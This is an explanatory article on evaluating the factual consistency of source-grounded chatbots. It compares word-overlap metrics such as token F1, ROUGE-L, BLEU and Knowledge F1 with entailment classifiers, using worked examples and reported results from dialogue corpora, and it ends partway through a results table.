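# Measuring factual consistency in open-domain dialogue: word-overlap metrics and model-based alternatives

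## What a source-based chatbot does and how its metrics are tested

Open-domain dialogue is conversation without a fixed task, such as a chat about a film or a news story. Some chatbots answer from a passage of text, often from Wikipedia, which a search program or a developer supplies at each turn. Their replies are fluent, but they also make statements that the passage contradicts or does not contain. A reply is factually consistent if the passage supports every factual claim in it. (Papers also call this faithfulness, groundedness or attribution.) Checking every reply by hand is slow and expensive, so developers use metrics, which are programs that compute a score from the text of the reply. The oldest metrics count shared words, and critics doubt that such a count can capture meaning. Judging whether the critics are right requires knowing exactly what the chatbot has to do and how researchers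 grade a metric.

### The task

*Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2021) describes the task in terms of what the chatbot receives and what it must produce. At turn n, it receives the dialogue history H = (u₁, …, uₙ₋₁) and a source text K, which the paper calls the knowledge. It must then produce a reply uₙ that is coherent with H and supported by some part of K.

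A good reply takes a fact from the source text, puts it mostly in new words, and responds to what the partner has just said. In one conversation between two people, for example, a speaker has mentioned working as a lifeguard, and the source text states that in some areas "the lifeguard service also carries out mountain rescues". The other speaker replies that, from what they have heard, "lifeguards also help with other sorts of emergencies, like mountain rescues", and asks whether that is part of the job too.

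*Q²* (Honovich, Choshen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a chatbot misstating its source. The chatbot replied that "the symptoms of asthma are recurring and reversible". According to the source, the symptoms are variable and recurring, and the airflow obstruction is reversible. The reply is wrong even though the words "symptoms", "recurring" and "reversible" all occur in the source.

A reply can also be fully supported by the source but ignore the conversation. *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton et al., 2022) calls such replies uncooperative. In one of its examples, the reply to a person who cannot find a job is a definition of marketing. The paper also reports tests of a chatbot trained to stay close to its source. On one corpus, 42 percent of the chatbot's replies were uncooperative, and most of these copied large pieces of the source. A consistency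 metric does not measure this failure, so a high score is not evidence of a good conversation.

### Three corpora

Most of the experiments rest on three English collections of conversations between paid crowdworkers.

*Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018) paired a curious "apprentice" with a "wizard" who could read Wikipedia. Before each reply, the wizard looked through paragraphs that a search program had found, clicked on one sentence and wrote a message based on it. Wizards were instructed not to parrot the sentence. They chose no sentence in 6.2 percent of turns.

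The conversations in CMU-DoG discuss 30 films. Zhou, Prabhumoye and Black (2018), in *A Dataset for Document Grounded Conversations*, cut each film's Wikipedia article down to four sections, one with basic facts and reviews and three with key scenes. In about half the conversations, only one worker saw the document and tried to persuade the other to watch the film or to skip it. In the rest, both saw it. Zhou and colleagues then graded the conversations with BLEU, a count of word sequences that two texts share, reasoning that a good conversation uses more of the document. They rated 1,443 of the 4,112 conversations low-quality because the overlap was too small. Word overlap was therefore already used to judge quality in this field when the data were collected.

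*Topical-Chat* (Gopalakrishnan, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2023) has the most mixed sources. Workers received reading sets made of Washington Post articles, openings of Wikipedia entries and fun facts from Reddit. Partners sometimes had the same set and sometimes different ones. Workers marked the source of each message and could choose "Personal Knowledge".

| Corpus | Conversations | Messages per conversation | Mean source length (words) |
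|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 22,311 | 9 | 27 |
| CMU-DoG | 4,112 | 31 | 215 |
| Topical-Chat | about 11,300 | 22 | 271 |

The source lengths are those Dziri and colleagues report for BEGIN, their benchmark of labelled chatbot replies. Other experiments use different amounts of text from the same corpora. *A Compare Aggregate Transformer for Understanding Document-grounded Dialogue* (2020) uses all four sections of a CMU-DoG document, around 800 words, while *Improving Factual Consistency for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Systems via Knowledge Enhancement and Alignment* (2023) keeps only the most relevant sentence, to match the lengths in Wizard of Wikipedia. Two results on CMU-DoG can therefore involve sources that differ roughly thirtyfold in length.

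The human replies in these corpora are a poor model of consistency. Dziri and colleagues had two linguists check samples of these replies against the source text. Wholly or partly unsupported replies made up 62 percent of the sample from Wizard of Wikipedia, 66.5 percent from CMU-DoG and 63.9 percent from Topical-Chat. Most of the unsupported material was opinion, feeling or personal experience, as one would expect in casual conversation. But some metrics compare a chatbot's reply with the reference reply, the one a human wrote at the same point in the conversation. A chatbot that matched those references perfectly would go beyond its source in most of its replies. Most of the metrics discussed here compare the reply with the source text instead.

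### Support by the source, and truth

One human reply in the audit is about the film *The Social Network*. The worker's passage describes how Mark Zuckerberg built a website for rating female students and how the Winklevoss twins then approached him. The worker says that Justin Timberlake is in the film, which is true but not stated in the passage, so the reply counts as unsupported.

*TRUE* (2022), a comparison of consistency metrics, defends the strict rule on the ground that judging whether a statement is true depends on what the judge knows and believes, whereas whether a given text supports it is a better-defined question. But the rule also counts against additions that may be useful. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) notes that correct additions could improve a summary, and the Timberlake remark plausibly made for a better chat. The rule also treats a reply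 that faithfully repeats an error in its source as consistent. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, accept this and leave the quality of the source to a separate measure.

Rashkin and colleagues also supply the most exact definition. A statement s is attributable to a source P if an ordinary hearer would affirm the sentence "According to P, s". Suppose the source gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release of his first solo album as November 1968. The statement that he was 25 when the album came out passes the test, although the hearer has to do a subtraction. (The number 25 does occur in the source, as a day of the month, so a word count would credit the match for the wrong reason.)

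*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) divides unsupported content into intrinsic hallucination, which misrepresents material in the source, and extrinsic hallucination, which adds material the source lacks. The asthma reply is intrinsic and the Timberlake reply is extrinsic. Paraphrase and sound inference are neither, so penalising them is an error.

### Why dialogue is harder to score than summaries

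Much of the work on consistency began with news summaries. A summary is meant only to restate the article, and it has no earlier turns of conversation to interpret. A chat reply can mix several kinds of content. The lifeguard reply contains a claim about what the speaker has heard, a fact from the source and a question, and the source could support only the fact.

Opinions and personal remarks cause the most trouble because researchers disagree about how to label them. One chatbot reply in *TRUE* combines "I've never heard of stamps" with a correct statement, taken from the source, about the word "philately". TRUE excludes personal statements from factual content, so the reply is consistent under its definition. BEGIN instructed annotators to count personal stories and opinions as unsupported information, which would make the same reply unsupported. A metric therefore cannot agree with both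 rules. Small talk raises a similar problem because a metric has to return a number even for a greeting, which has no factual content for a source to support.

The definition does not cover questions to the user, such as "Have you heard that album?", which contain no claim. Rashkin and colleagues leave such sentences to future work.

Pronouns cause a more mechanical difficulty. A reader cannot check "He was 25 years old" without knowing who "he" is and when he was that age, and both facts are in earlier turns. Rashkin and colleagues have annotators judge the sentence with these details filled in from the conversation, as "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released." A metric that takes only the reply and the source as input lacks this information. Honovich and colleagues report that unresolved pronouns spoil some of the questions their metric generates.

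Generic replies, such as "I don't know about that", make no claim that can be checked. Dziri and colleagues put them in a separate category, arguing that a chatbot that admits ignorance does less harm than one that invents an answer. However, TRUE labels generic replies as inconsistent when it converts an early version of BEGIN to two labels. Honovich and colleagues skipped replies that were only small talk when they collected consistent examples.

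Dialogue has been easier than summarisation in one respect, because its source texts have been shorter. Those in the three dialogue datasets in *TRUE* average 23 to 26 words and punctuation marks, compared with roughly 320 to 550 in the summarisation datasets. Good results on such short sources do not show that a metric works on a source a page long.

### The families of metric

Overlap metrics such as BLEU, ROUGE and token F1 score two texts by the words or word sequences they share. Knowledge F1 is token F1 between a reply and the source passage the human speaker used at that turn.

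Learned similarity metrics such as BERTScore, BLEURT and BARTScore use a neural network to estimate how close two texts are in meaning, so a synonym does not necessarily count as a mismatch.

Entailment classifiers come from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text, the premise, entails, contradicts or is neutral toward another, the hypothesis. For example, a source sentence in the Q² data describes Sephora as a French chain of cosmetics stores founded in 1969. With that sentence as the premise, the hypothesis "Sephora is a French company" is labelled entailment because it follows from the premise. "It's an American fashion company founded in 1854", which a chatbot produced, is a contradiction. "Sephora sells its own brand of lipstick" is neutral because the premise neither supports nor contradicts it. When NLI is used to measure consistency, the source is the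 premise and the reply is the hypothesis. Because the reply needs positive support, neutral normally counts as a failure, as does contradiction. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025) describes an automatic, NLI-based version of the yes-or-no judgement that Rashkin and colleagues ask people to make.

Question-based metrics generate questions from the reply and check whether the source gives the same answers. With judge models, the most recent family, a developer gives a language model the source and the reply and asks whether the source supports the reply.

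### Testing a metric against human labels

To test a metric, researchers collect replies, have people label each one, and compare the labels with the metric's scores. The labels are good but not perfect. Honovich and colleagues' three annotators reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.853 on a sample of 100 replies, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A manual check of 100 random examples from the datasets in *TRUE* found ten wrong labels. The replies also come from models that are now small and old (BEGIN's come from systems built on GPT-2, T5 and BART), and current chatbots may make a different mix of errors.

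Researchers traditionally compare a metric's scores with human judgements by computing a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the scores and judgements follow a straight line, while Spearman's uses only their rank order. A correlation is a convenient summary, but a developer cannot work out from it how many bad replies a filter would let through.

ROC AUC comes closer to that. It is the probability that the metric scores a randomly chosen consistent reply above a randomly chosen inconsistent one, so 50 percent is chance and 100 percent is perfect separation. Take five replies. People have labelled three of them consistent, and the metric gives these three 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The two inconsistent replies get 0.7 and 0.2. That makes six pairs of one consistent and one inconsistent reply:

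- 0.9 beats both 0.7 and 0.2, so two pairs are in the right order.
- 0.6 beats 0.2 but loses to 0.7.
- 0.4 beats 0.2 but loses to 0.7.

The metric ranks four of the six pairs correctly, so its ROC AUC is 66.7 percent. Real metrics can be this weak. TRUE reports a ROC AUC of 65.9 percent for token F1 between reply and source on the Q² replies.

ROC AUC requires no cut-off score, but a filter needs one to separate good replies from bad. Balanced accuracy measures how well the metric labels replies at a given cut-off. It averages the share of consistent replies that the metric labels correctly and the share of inconsistent replies that it labels correctly. With a cut-off of 0.5, the metric in the example accepts two of the three consistent replies and rejects one of the two inconsistent ones, so its balanced accuracy is (66.7 + 50) / 2, or 58.3 percent. Averaging the shares matters when one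 label is rare. In one of TRUE's summarisation datasets, only 10.2 percent of the texts are consistent. A program that rejected every text would be right 89.8 percent of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50 percent.

### Single replies and whole chatbots

All of these are reply-level tests, which require the metric to be right about each individual reply. In a less demanding system-level test, researchers average the metric's scores over all of each chatbot's replies and check whether the averages rank the chatbots in the same order as the human labels do.

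A metric that judges single replies poorly can still rank chatbots correctly, because its errors tend to cancel out when averaged over many replies. For example, a metric that accepts 60 percent of consistent replies and 40 percent of inconsistent ones is right 60 percent of the time on any single reply, which is not much better than a coin toss. If three chatbots give inconsistent replies 10, 30 and 50 percent of the time, the metric accepts about 58, 54 and 50 percent of their replies. With 10,000 replies from each chatbot, chance moves these figures by only about half a percentage point, so the metric ranks the chatbots correctly and the system-level correlation is close to 1. A developer could use this metric to choose between chatbots, but not to block inconsistent replies before users read them.

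Honovich and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same data. For the system-level test, they simulated chatbots by drawing labelled replies at random, 5 to 25 percent of them inconsistent. An NLI model that compared the source directly with the whole reply had an average correlation of 0.92 with the human ranking, and plain word overlap reached 0.88. For the reply-level test, they set a cut-off of 0.5, and the same NLI model was right on 65.3 percent of replies. It caught 83.7 percent of the inconsistent replies but accepted only 46.8 percent of the consistent ones. Their own metric, Q², had an average correlation of 0.98 on the system-level test and was right on 77.3 percent of replies on the reply-level test.

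The simulated chatbots were designed to differ only in their share of errors, but real ones also differ in style, which can make average scores misleading. Honovich and colleagues drew their replies from two systems, MemNet and dodecaDialogue. In the conversations they labelled, chosen partly for containing errors, about 50 percent of MemNet's replies and 34 percent of dodecaDialogue's were inconsistent. Yet on random samples of 150 replies, MemNet's average BLEU score against the source was 11.7 and dodecaDialogue's was 3.8. Even MemNet's inconsistent replies had a higher average BLEU (7.5) than dodecaDialogue's consistent ones (5.1). Ranking by BLEU would therefore have favoured the less reliable chatbot, most likely because that chatbot reused more of the source's phrasing.

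## Knowledge F1: scoring a reply by the words it shares with its source

Overlap metrics differ in how they count shared words and in whether they compare the reply with the reference reply or the source text. The formulas are the same for both comparisons, but they measure different things, so evidence against one comparison is not necessarily evidence against the other.

### The formulas

Token F1 ignores word order. Call the reply r and the other text t, and write |r| and |t| for their lengths in tokens (here, lower-case words without punctuation). Let m be the number of tokens they share, where a repeated word counts only as often as it occurs in both texts. Precision, P = m/|r|, is the share of the reply's tokens that also occur in the other text. Recall, R = m/|t|, is the share of the other text's tokens that also occur in the reply. Token F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

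F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 2m / (|r| + |t|)

ROUGE-L takes some account of order. It replaces m with L, the length of the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If precision and recall have equal weight, the formula is:

ROUGE-L = 2L / (|r| + |t|)

An example from Lin (2004), who presented ROUGE as a way to grade summaries, shows the difference between token F1 and ROUGE-L. The reference is "police killed the gunman". The sentences "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share three of its four words, so both have a token F1 of 0.75. In the first sentence, all three shared words appear in the same order as in the reference, so ROUGE-L is also 0.75. In the second, only "the gunman" keeps that order, so ROUGE-L drops to 0.50.

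BLEU counts n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, designed it for machine translation. For each n from 1 to 4, the program computes pₙ, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in a reference. It counts each n-gram at most as often as a reference contains it. Without this limit, an output consisting of "the" seven times would have perfect precision against "The cat is on the mat". With it, the precision is 2/7. Very short outputs could still score too well, so a brevity penalty BP lowers the result when the outputs are shorter than the references:

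BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is 1 if the outputs are longer than the references, and otherwise e^(1 − reference length / output length). Because the formula multiplies the precisions, the score is zero if any of them is zero. Papineni and colleagues expected this to be extremely rare in a test corpus of reasonable size, but it is routine when the text is a single chat message.

### Comparison with a reference reply

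Dialogue researchers adopted these metrics from translation and summarisation to compare chatbot replies with reference replies. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, objected that good replies to the same message need not share any words. In their example, one speaker suggests seeing a movie, and the human reference reply is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." A chatbot's reply, "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!", is just as sensible but shares no words with the reference, so its BLEU score is 0.

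They tested how much this matters on 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, a collection of technical chats. Each conversation had five candidate replies: one drawn at random, three selected or generated by chatbots, and one from a human. Volunteers from a computer science department rated how appropriate each reply was, from 1 to 5. On Twitter, the Spearman correlation with these ratings was 0.36 for BLEU-2, which compares sequences of up to two words, and 0.12 for ROUGE-L, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 100 replies. On Ubuntu, none of the metrics correlated significantly with the ratings. Ratings from random halves of the volunteers correlated at about 0.95, so noisy ratings do not explain the metrics' low correlations.

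Part of the 0.36 came from punctuation and very common words, which have little bearing on meaning. When Liu and colleagues removed them, the figure fell to 0.20. BLEU-2 also varied with length, averaging 0.074 for replies within about six words of the reference's length and 0.042 for the rest, although people rated the two groups almost equally.

This is strong evidence that reference overlap is a poor measure of whether a reply is appropriate. It has little bearing on factual consistency, because these conversations had no source text and nobody asked the volunteers whether the replies were supported.

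Reference replies have a different defect when used to measure consistency. Most of them go beyond the source, as the audit by Dziri and colleagues found. When crowdworkers checked a larger sample of 4,000 replies from Wizard of Wikipedia, they put the unsupported share at 74.4 percent, even higher than the linguists had. In one conversation from that corpus, a human asked for a favourite Elvis song names "Hounddog" and adds that a grandfather heard Elvis sing it live in Memphis. A chatbot could match that reply closely only by making up the same anecdote, and one that kept to its source would lose points for every word of the anecdote it left out.

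### Knowledge F1 and Rare F1

In *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) built chatbots that search Wikipedia before replying. They wanted to know whether the chatbots used the facts they found or merely picked up common words from the retrieved pages. One of the metrics they used was Knowledge F1, which compares the words in the reply with those in the passage the human speaker used. It requires a corpus that records which passage that was, such as Wizard of Wikipedia or CMU-DoG.

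On Wizard of Wikipedia, adding retrieval to the language model BART raised ordinary F1 against the reference only from 21.0 to 22.5 (on a scale of 0 to 100), but it raised Knowledge F1 from 17.7 to 26.0. Shuster and colleagues concluded that the improvement came from better use of knowledge. BART scored 17.7 with no source to draw on, so common words, topic words and facts learned in training are enough to produce a score of that size.

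High scores are also a problem. A program that repeats the passage word for word scores 100, while the human replies score 35.9. BART scores 61.2 when given the passage the human used, well above the human replies it was trained on. On CMU-DoG, the human replies score only 5.2, below the 6.6 that BART scores without any source. A higher Knowledge F1 therefore means that a reply's wording is closer to the passage, which beyond some point means more copying.

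When a chatbot chooses its own passages, Knowledge F1 measures the choice of passage as well as consistency. In one of the retrieval systems, the top five results contained the human's sentence only 36.8 percent of the time on familiar topics. A chatbot that faithfully reported a different passage would have a low Knowledge F1. The metric isolates consistency better when the chatbot receives the same passage as the human.

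Rare F1 excludes common words, which can inflate an F1 score. *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (2019), the organisers' report on a chatbot competition, describes a program that answered every message with "i am you to do and your is like". It had a reference F1 of 19.6 on the test set, while the leading entrant had 19.5. Shuster and colleagues therefore ranked words by their frequency in all the human messages and computed F1 only on those in the lower half of the cumulative distribution. This removes the small set of words that makes up half of all running text.

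One of their conversations, about the footballer Thierry Henry, shows why this helps. The reference reply is "He was good. he is a retired French professional footballer". BART without retrieval called Henry a great player and falsely said he was "born in 1931" and "played for England's youth teams". Its token F1 against the reference is 0.37, and all five matches are words such as "he", "is" and "a". A retrieval-based chatbot correctly gave his year of birth as 1977 and described him as a French professional coach and former player. Its token F1 is only slightly higher, at 0.41, but its matches include "French" and "professional". Rare F1 would discard the false reply's matches and keep those two. But it still compares the reply with the reference, so a reply can gain credit for repeating any unsupported material the reference contains.

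To check the metrics, researchers in the same laboratory rated 100 replies from each of nine chatbots. They judged, among other things, whether a reply contained some correct knowledge, whether any of the reply was factually incorrect, and whether it was engaging. The Pearson correlations across the chatbots were as follows.

| Metric | Correct knowledge | Incorrect content | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|
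| F1 with the reference reply | 0.61 | −0.55 | 0.10 |
| Knowledge F1 | 0.94 | −0.95 | −0.66 |
| Rare F1 | 0.87 | −0.84 | −0.40 |

The correlation of −0.95 is a system-level result from only nine chatbots, one of which is far from the others, so it doesn't establish that Knowledge F1 detects errors almost perfectly. Raters found incorrect content in 68.2 percent of the replies from BART without retrieval, compared with 7.9 to 21.5 percent for the eight chatbots with retrieval. Any metric that separates BART without retrieval from the rest will correlate strongly with the raters' judgments. Among the other eight, Shuster and colleagues' published scores give a correlation of about −0.7. Two of those eight have almost the same Knowledge F1 (24.6 and 24.4), yet raters found errors in 9.6 percent of one's replies and 20.9 percent of the other's. In addition, raters were asked whether the content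 was true, not whether the source supported it.

Even so, Knowledge F1 detected a problem that reference F1 missed. When one chatbot retrieved 25 documents instead of 5, the share of its replies with incorrect content rose from 7.9 to 19.8 percent. Its Knowledge F1 on unfamiliar topics fell from 25.5 to 22.3, but its reference F1 rose from 22.0 to 22.7, so reference F1 alone would have favored the worse setting.

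### One source sentence, four replies

None of this shows whether word overlap can distinguish a supported reply from an unsupported one. The difficulty is easy to calculate for an example from Honovich and colleagues' data. The source is "During that time, French cuisine was heavily influenced by Italian cuisine." The chatbot dodecaDialogue reversed the claim, replying "in that time italian cuisine was influenced by french cuisine".

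The source has 11 tokens and the reply has 10. They share nine: "that", "time", "french", "italian", "was", "influenced", "by" and "cuisine" twice. The only unmatched token in the reply is "in". Precision is 9/10, recall is 9/11, and token F1 is 18/21, or 0.86. For ROUGE-L, the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts is "that time cuisine was influenced by cuisine", so L = 7 and ROUGE-L is 14/21, or 0.67.

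Now suppose another chatbot had replied, "Italian cooking left a deep mark on what the French ate back then." This is a fair paraphrase of the source, in 13 tokens. It shares only "italian" and "french", so its token F1 is 4/24, or 0.17. The two words are also in the opposite order from the source, which leaves L = 1 and a ROUGE-L of 2/24, or 0.08. (Some programs delete articles before counting, which would raise the token F1 only to 0.18.)

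Two more replies help explain the pattern. One copies the source but inserts "not" before "heavily". The other changes the sentence from passive to active but keeps its meaning.

| Reply | Supported by the source | Token F1 | ROUGE-L | BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In that time Italian cuisine was influenced by French cuisine | No | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| During that time, French cuisine was not heavily influenced by Italian cuisine | No | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
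| Italian cuisine heavily influenced French cuisine during that time | Yes | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Italian cooking left a deep mark on what the French ate back then | Yes | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0 |

The reversal lowers the ROUGE-L score only a little, because it puts only two words out of order. The chatbot's sentence scores 0.67, and it would have scored 0.86 with "French" and "Italian" in their proper places and nothing else changed. Changing the sentence from passive to active preserves its meaning but moves nearly every word. The longest series of words still in order is "cuisine heavily influenced cuisine", so the correct active sentence scores 0.40, well below the reversal. ROUGE-L measures how much the word order has changed, but in English a large change can preserve the meaning and a small one can destroy it.

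BLEU does no better. The reversal and the correct active sentence get nearly the same BLEU-2 score. The standard version, which uses sequences of up to four words, gives the reversal 0 because the reversal shares no three-word sequence with the source. But it also gives the paraphrase 0, and the sentence with "not" still scores highly.

### Why no cut-off works

A filter accepts the paraphrase only if its token F1 cut-off is 0.17 or lower, and it then also accepts the reversal and the negation. Rejecting the negation requires a cut-off above 0.96, which would also reject both supported replies.

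In general, each mismatched word lowers token F1 by about the same amount, whatever it does to the meaning. If a reply copies a source of n distinct words but gets one number wrong, its F1 is (n − 1)/n. If it copies everything and inserts "not", its F1 is 2n/(2n + 1). For a source of 27 words, the average in Wizard of Wikipedia, these scores are 0.96 and 0.98. A reply that copies everything but swaps two names still scores a perfect 1. Paraphrasing the source lowers the score with every word replaced.

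Replies from actual chatbots have the same problem in milder forms. One reply in Honovich and colleagues' data states that coffee is "very acidic" and "has stimulating effects on humans", where the source has "slightly acidic" and "a stimulating effect". The wrong adverb and the harmless plural each reduce the number of matching words by one, and correcting either would raise token F1 from 0.54 to 0.62. Another reply states that Madonna was born in 1968 and raised in New York City. According to the source, she was born and raised in Michigan and moved to New York in 1978. "Born", "raised" and "New York City" all match, and the reply's token F1 is 0.52, three times that of the correct paraphrase about French food.

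However, this argument proves only that overlap must misjudge some pairs of replies, not that such pairs are common in a given chatbot's output. If a chatbot hardly ever paraphrases, few supported replies will have low scores, and most words that are missing from the source will add content. How well overlap works therefore depends on how the chatbot writes, which has to be measured.

### The case for counting words

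Word-overlap metrics were originally developed because human evaluation is slow and expensive. Papineni and colleagues pointed out that it can take weeks or months, while developers change their systems daily and need to know at once which changes helped. Counting words takes almost no computing power, and anyone who runs the same program on the same replies gets the same score. Overlap is therefore useful for frequent, rough checks during development, but the objection that it misjudges meaning still applies, because a reproducible score can be wrong.

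Overlap also needs no training, and neural metrics do not always do better. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* calls lexical matching simple and effective but unable to handle variation in syntax or meaning. It also warns that neural metrics introduce errors of their own. On the legal question-answering benchmark *KoBLEX* (2025), token F1 had a Pearson correlation of 0.61 with human scores, while an existing faithfulness score based on a language model had only 0.07. But a judge model with detailed instructions for the task reached 0.85, so these results show the risk of replacing overlap carelessly more than they support using it.

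A third reply to the critics is to add more references, so that a different wording has a better chance of matching one of them. BLEU allows for this. In Papineni and colleagues' tests, a human translator scored 0.26 against two references and 0.35 against four. Adding references reduces the penalty on paraphrase but doesn't help with negation or swapped roles, because an extra reference can add matches for an inconsistent reply but cannot remove any. It also suits translation better than conversation. Liu and colleagues concluded that open dialogue would need too many references because the range of reasonable replies is so wide. When replies are compared with a source text, a developer could in principle write several paraphrases of each passage, but that would give up much of the saving in cost.

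Papineni and colleagues also noted that BLEU needs to match human judgement only on average over a test corpus, not on each sentence. A system that writes "East Asian economy" loses points if every reference has "economy of East Asia", but its competitors lose points in the same way, so the effect cancels out. In their experiment, BLEU ranked three translation programs and two human translators in the same order as the human judges did. This answers the examples about single replies as long as the systems being compared copy to a similar degree, but MemNet and dodecaDialogue probably did not.

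Dziri and colleagues computed ROUGE-L scores between replies and their sources, and the scores only sometimes matched how well the replies were supported. On CMU-DoG, three chatbots scored 4.6, 5.1 and 6.9, and 81.5, 72.5 and 67.0 percent of their replies were wholly or partly unsupported, so ROUGE-L ranked the chatbots correctly. But human replies scored lowest, at 4.1, although a slightly smaller share of them (66.5 percent) was unsupported than of any chatbot's. On Topical-Chat, human replies again had the lowest score and the smallest unsupported share.

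The strongest defence of overlap is that it often tracks consistency when chatbots stay close to the source's wording. In Honovich and colleagues' data, dodecaDialogue's consistent replies had an average token overlap of 0.43 with the source, and its inconsistent ones 0.30. For MemNet, the other chatbot, the figures were 0.53 and 0.27. Overlap even beat an entailment classifier on one of the datasets in *TRUE*. Similarly, in question answering, token scores make more sense when a system extracts its answer from a passage than when it composes one freely, according to *PEDANTS* (2024). If the supported replies are mostly copies, a cut-off could work after all, because few of them will score in the low range where paraphrases end up.

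A word-overlap metric can also work better if its formula suits the task. Knowledge F1 includes recall, so it penalises a reply for leaving out parts of the source. A ten-word reply made entirely of words from a 215-word document has a Knowledge F1 of only 0.09. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) therefore proposes K-Precision, which keeps only precision, the share of the reply's tokens that occur in the source. The paper tested both metrics on 544 answers that four language models had written from a given passage. Knowledge F1 had a Spearman correlation of −0.10 with human labels, and K-Precision had 0.50. GPT-4, the best of the judge models, reached 0.55, while a judge based on GPT-3.5 reached only 0.24. A classifier that other researchers had trained to detect unsupported replies in dialogue reached 0.11. Dropping recall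 therefore removes much of Knowledge F1's weakness on long sources.

K-Precision still doesn't account for meaning. It gives the reversed reply about French cuisine 0.90 and the paraphrase 0.15. It did well on those 544 answers partly because the passage fully supported about 85 percent of them and partly supported only 9 percent. The partly supported answers tended to follow the passage's wording with small changes. In one, GPT-3.5 gave a dragonfly's average cruising speed as 10 to 15 miles per hour, where the passage had 9.9. Word counts are least likely to catch such errors, so a test set with more of them would have been harder for K-Precision.

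## Entailment classifiers trained for dialogue: Dialogue NLI, Conv-FEVER and DialFact

Token F1 gives the reversed reply about French cuisine a high score because it ignores which cuisine influenced the other. An entailment classifier might do better because it is a neural network that processes both texts together, including their word order, and is trained on many thousands of labelled pairs.

### From classifier to metric

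To use a classifier as a metric, a developer enters the source as the premise and the reply as the hypothesis. The classifier returns probabilities for entailment (e), neutral (n) and contradiction (c), which add up to 1. The simplest metric is e itself, and a filter accepts replies whose e is above a cut-off.

The order of the two texts matters because entailment can hold in only one direction. The source sentence about Sephora entails "Sephora is a French company", but that claim does not entail the source sentence. If the developer swapped the texts, the metric would penalise a reply for leaving out details from the source.

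The developer also has to decide how to treat a neutral label. Honovich and colleagues gave a reply 1 point for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, so a neutral reply lowered a chatbot's average score half as much as a contradiction did. In their reply-level test, a reply had to score above 0.5 to pass, so neutral replies failed along with contradictions.

This decision matters for the French cuisine pair. The chatbot's reversal is strictly neutral, since each cuisine could have influenced the other, though many people would call it a contradiction. A metric that rejected only contradictions might accept it, whereas e should be low under either label. The version with "not" is a plain contradiction, so its e should also be low. The paraphrase about what the French ate follows from the source, so its e should be high. If the classifier works as intended, which depends largely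 on its training data, one cut-off on e separates the supported replies from the unsupported ones, which no cut-off on token F1 can do.

### Dialogue NLI: consistency with a persona

Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018), in *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, built an NLI dataset from chats in which each speaker had a persona, a short list of facts such as "I have a pet dog". Crowdworkers summarised each fact as a triple, for example (i, have_pet, dog), and a program attached the triples to chat messages that expressed the same fact. Two sentences with the same triple formed an entailment pair. Two sentences with conflicting triples, such as liking and disliking cooking, formed a contradiction pair, as did sentences in which the program had changed a number. Neutral pairs combined a persona sentence with a greeting or an unrelated fact. The training set has 310,110 pairs.

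For the test set, Welleck and colleagues collected three human labels per pair and kept the 12,376 pairs for which at least two agreed with the automatic label. The best model they trained classified 92.5 percent of these correctly. Another model classified 90.0 percent correctly when trained on Dialogue NLI, but only 47.0 percent when trained on SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions.

"Dialogue Natural Language Inference" also used the best model to rank candidate replies lower when they contradicted a chatbot's persona. In conversations with people, the estimated share of contradictory messages fell from 25 to 16 percent. The estimates had standard deviations of 8 and 6 percentage points, so the improvement is uncertain.

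The premise in Dialogue NLI is a sentence about the speaker, whereas a source-based chatbot needs one that is a passage about the world. Dialogue NLI also defines contradiction more loosely. "I'm a lawyer" and "I'm a doctor" count as contradictory because the same person is unlikely to say both.

### Conv-FEVER: altered Wikipedia replies

Santhanam, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2021), in *Rome was built in 1776*, made training data for chatbots that use Wikipedia. They took 68,957 human replies from Wizard of Wikipedia as consistent examples and created 318,937 inconsistent ones automatically:

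- Random pairing (137,914 examples) replaced the reply or the source with one from another conversation.
- Negation (107,845) turned a statement in the reply or the source into its opposite, as in "the restrictions weren't lifted".
- Entity swapping (73,178) exchanged a name or date for another, such as 1995 for 1971.

Santhanam and colleagues trained the language model BERT first on FEVER, a collection of claims to check against Wikipedia, and then on these pairs. To test it, they used a small GPT-2 model to write 1,000 replies from the passages the human speakers had used. Three annotators excluded replies that were irrelevant or had nothing to verify and labelled the other 584. They also ran several existing classifiers on the same replies, counting "not enough info", the fact-checking term for neutral, as inconsistent.

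| Training data | Consistent replies accepted (%) | Inconsistent replies caught (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conv-FEVER | 99.8 | 4.6 | 52.2 |
| FactCC (altered news summaries) | 73.0 | 41.1 | 57.1 |
| MNLI (general NLI) | 43.1 | 93.0 | 68.1 |
| VitaminC (Wikipedia edits) and FEVER | 53.4 | 85.2 | 69.3 |

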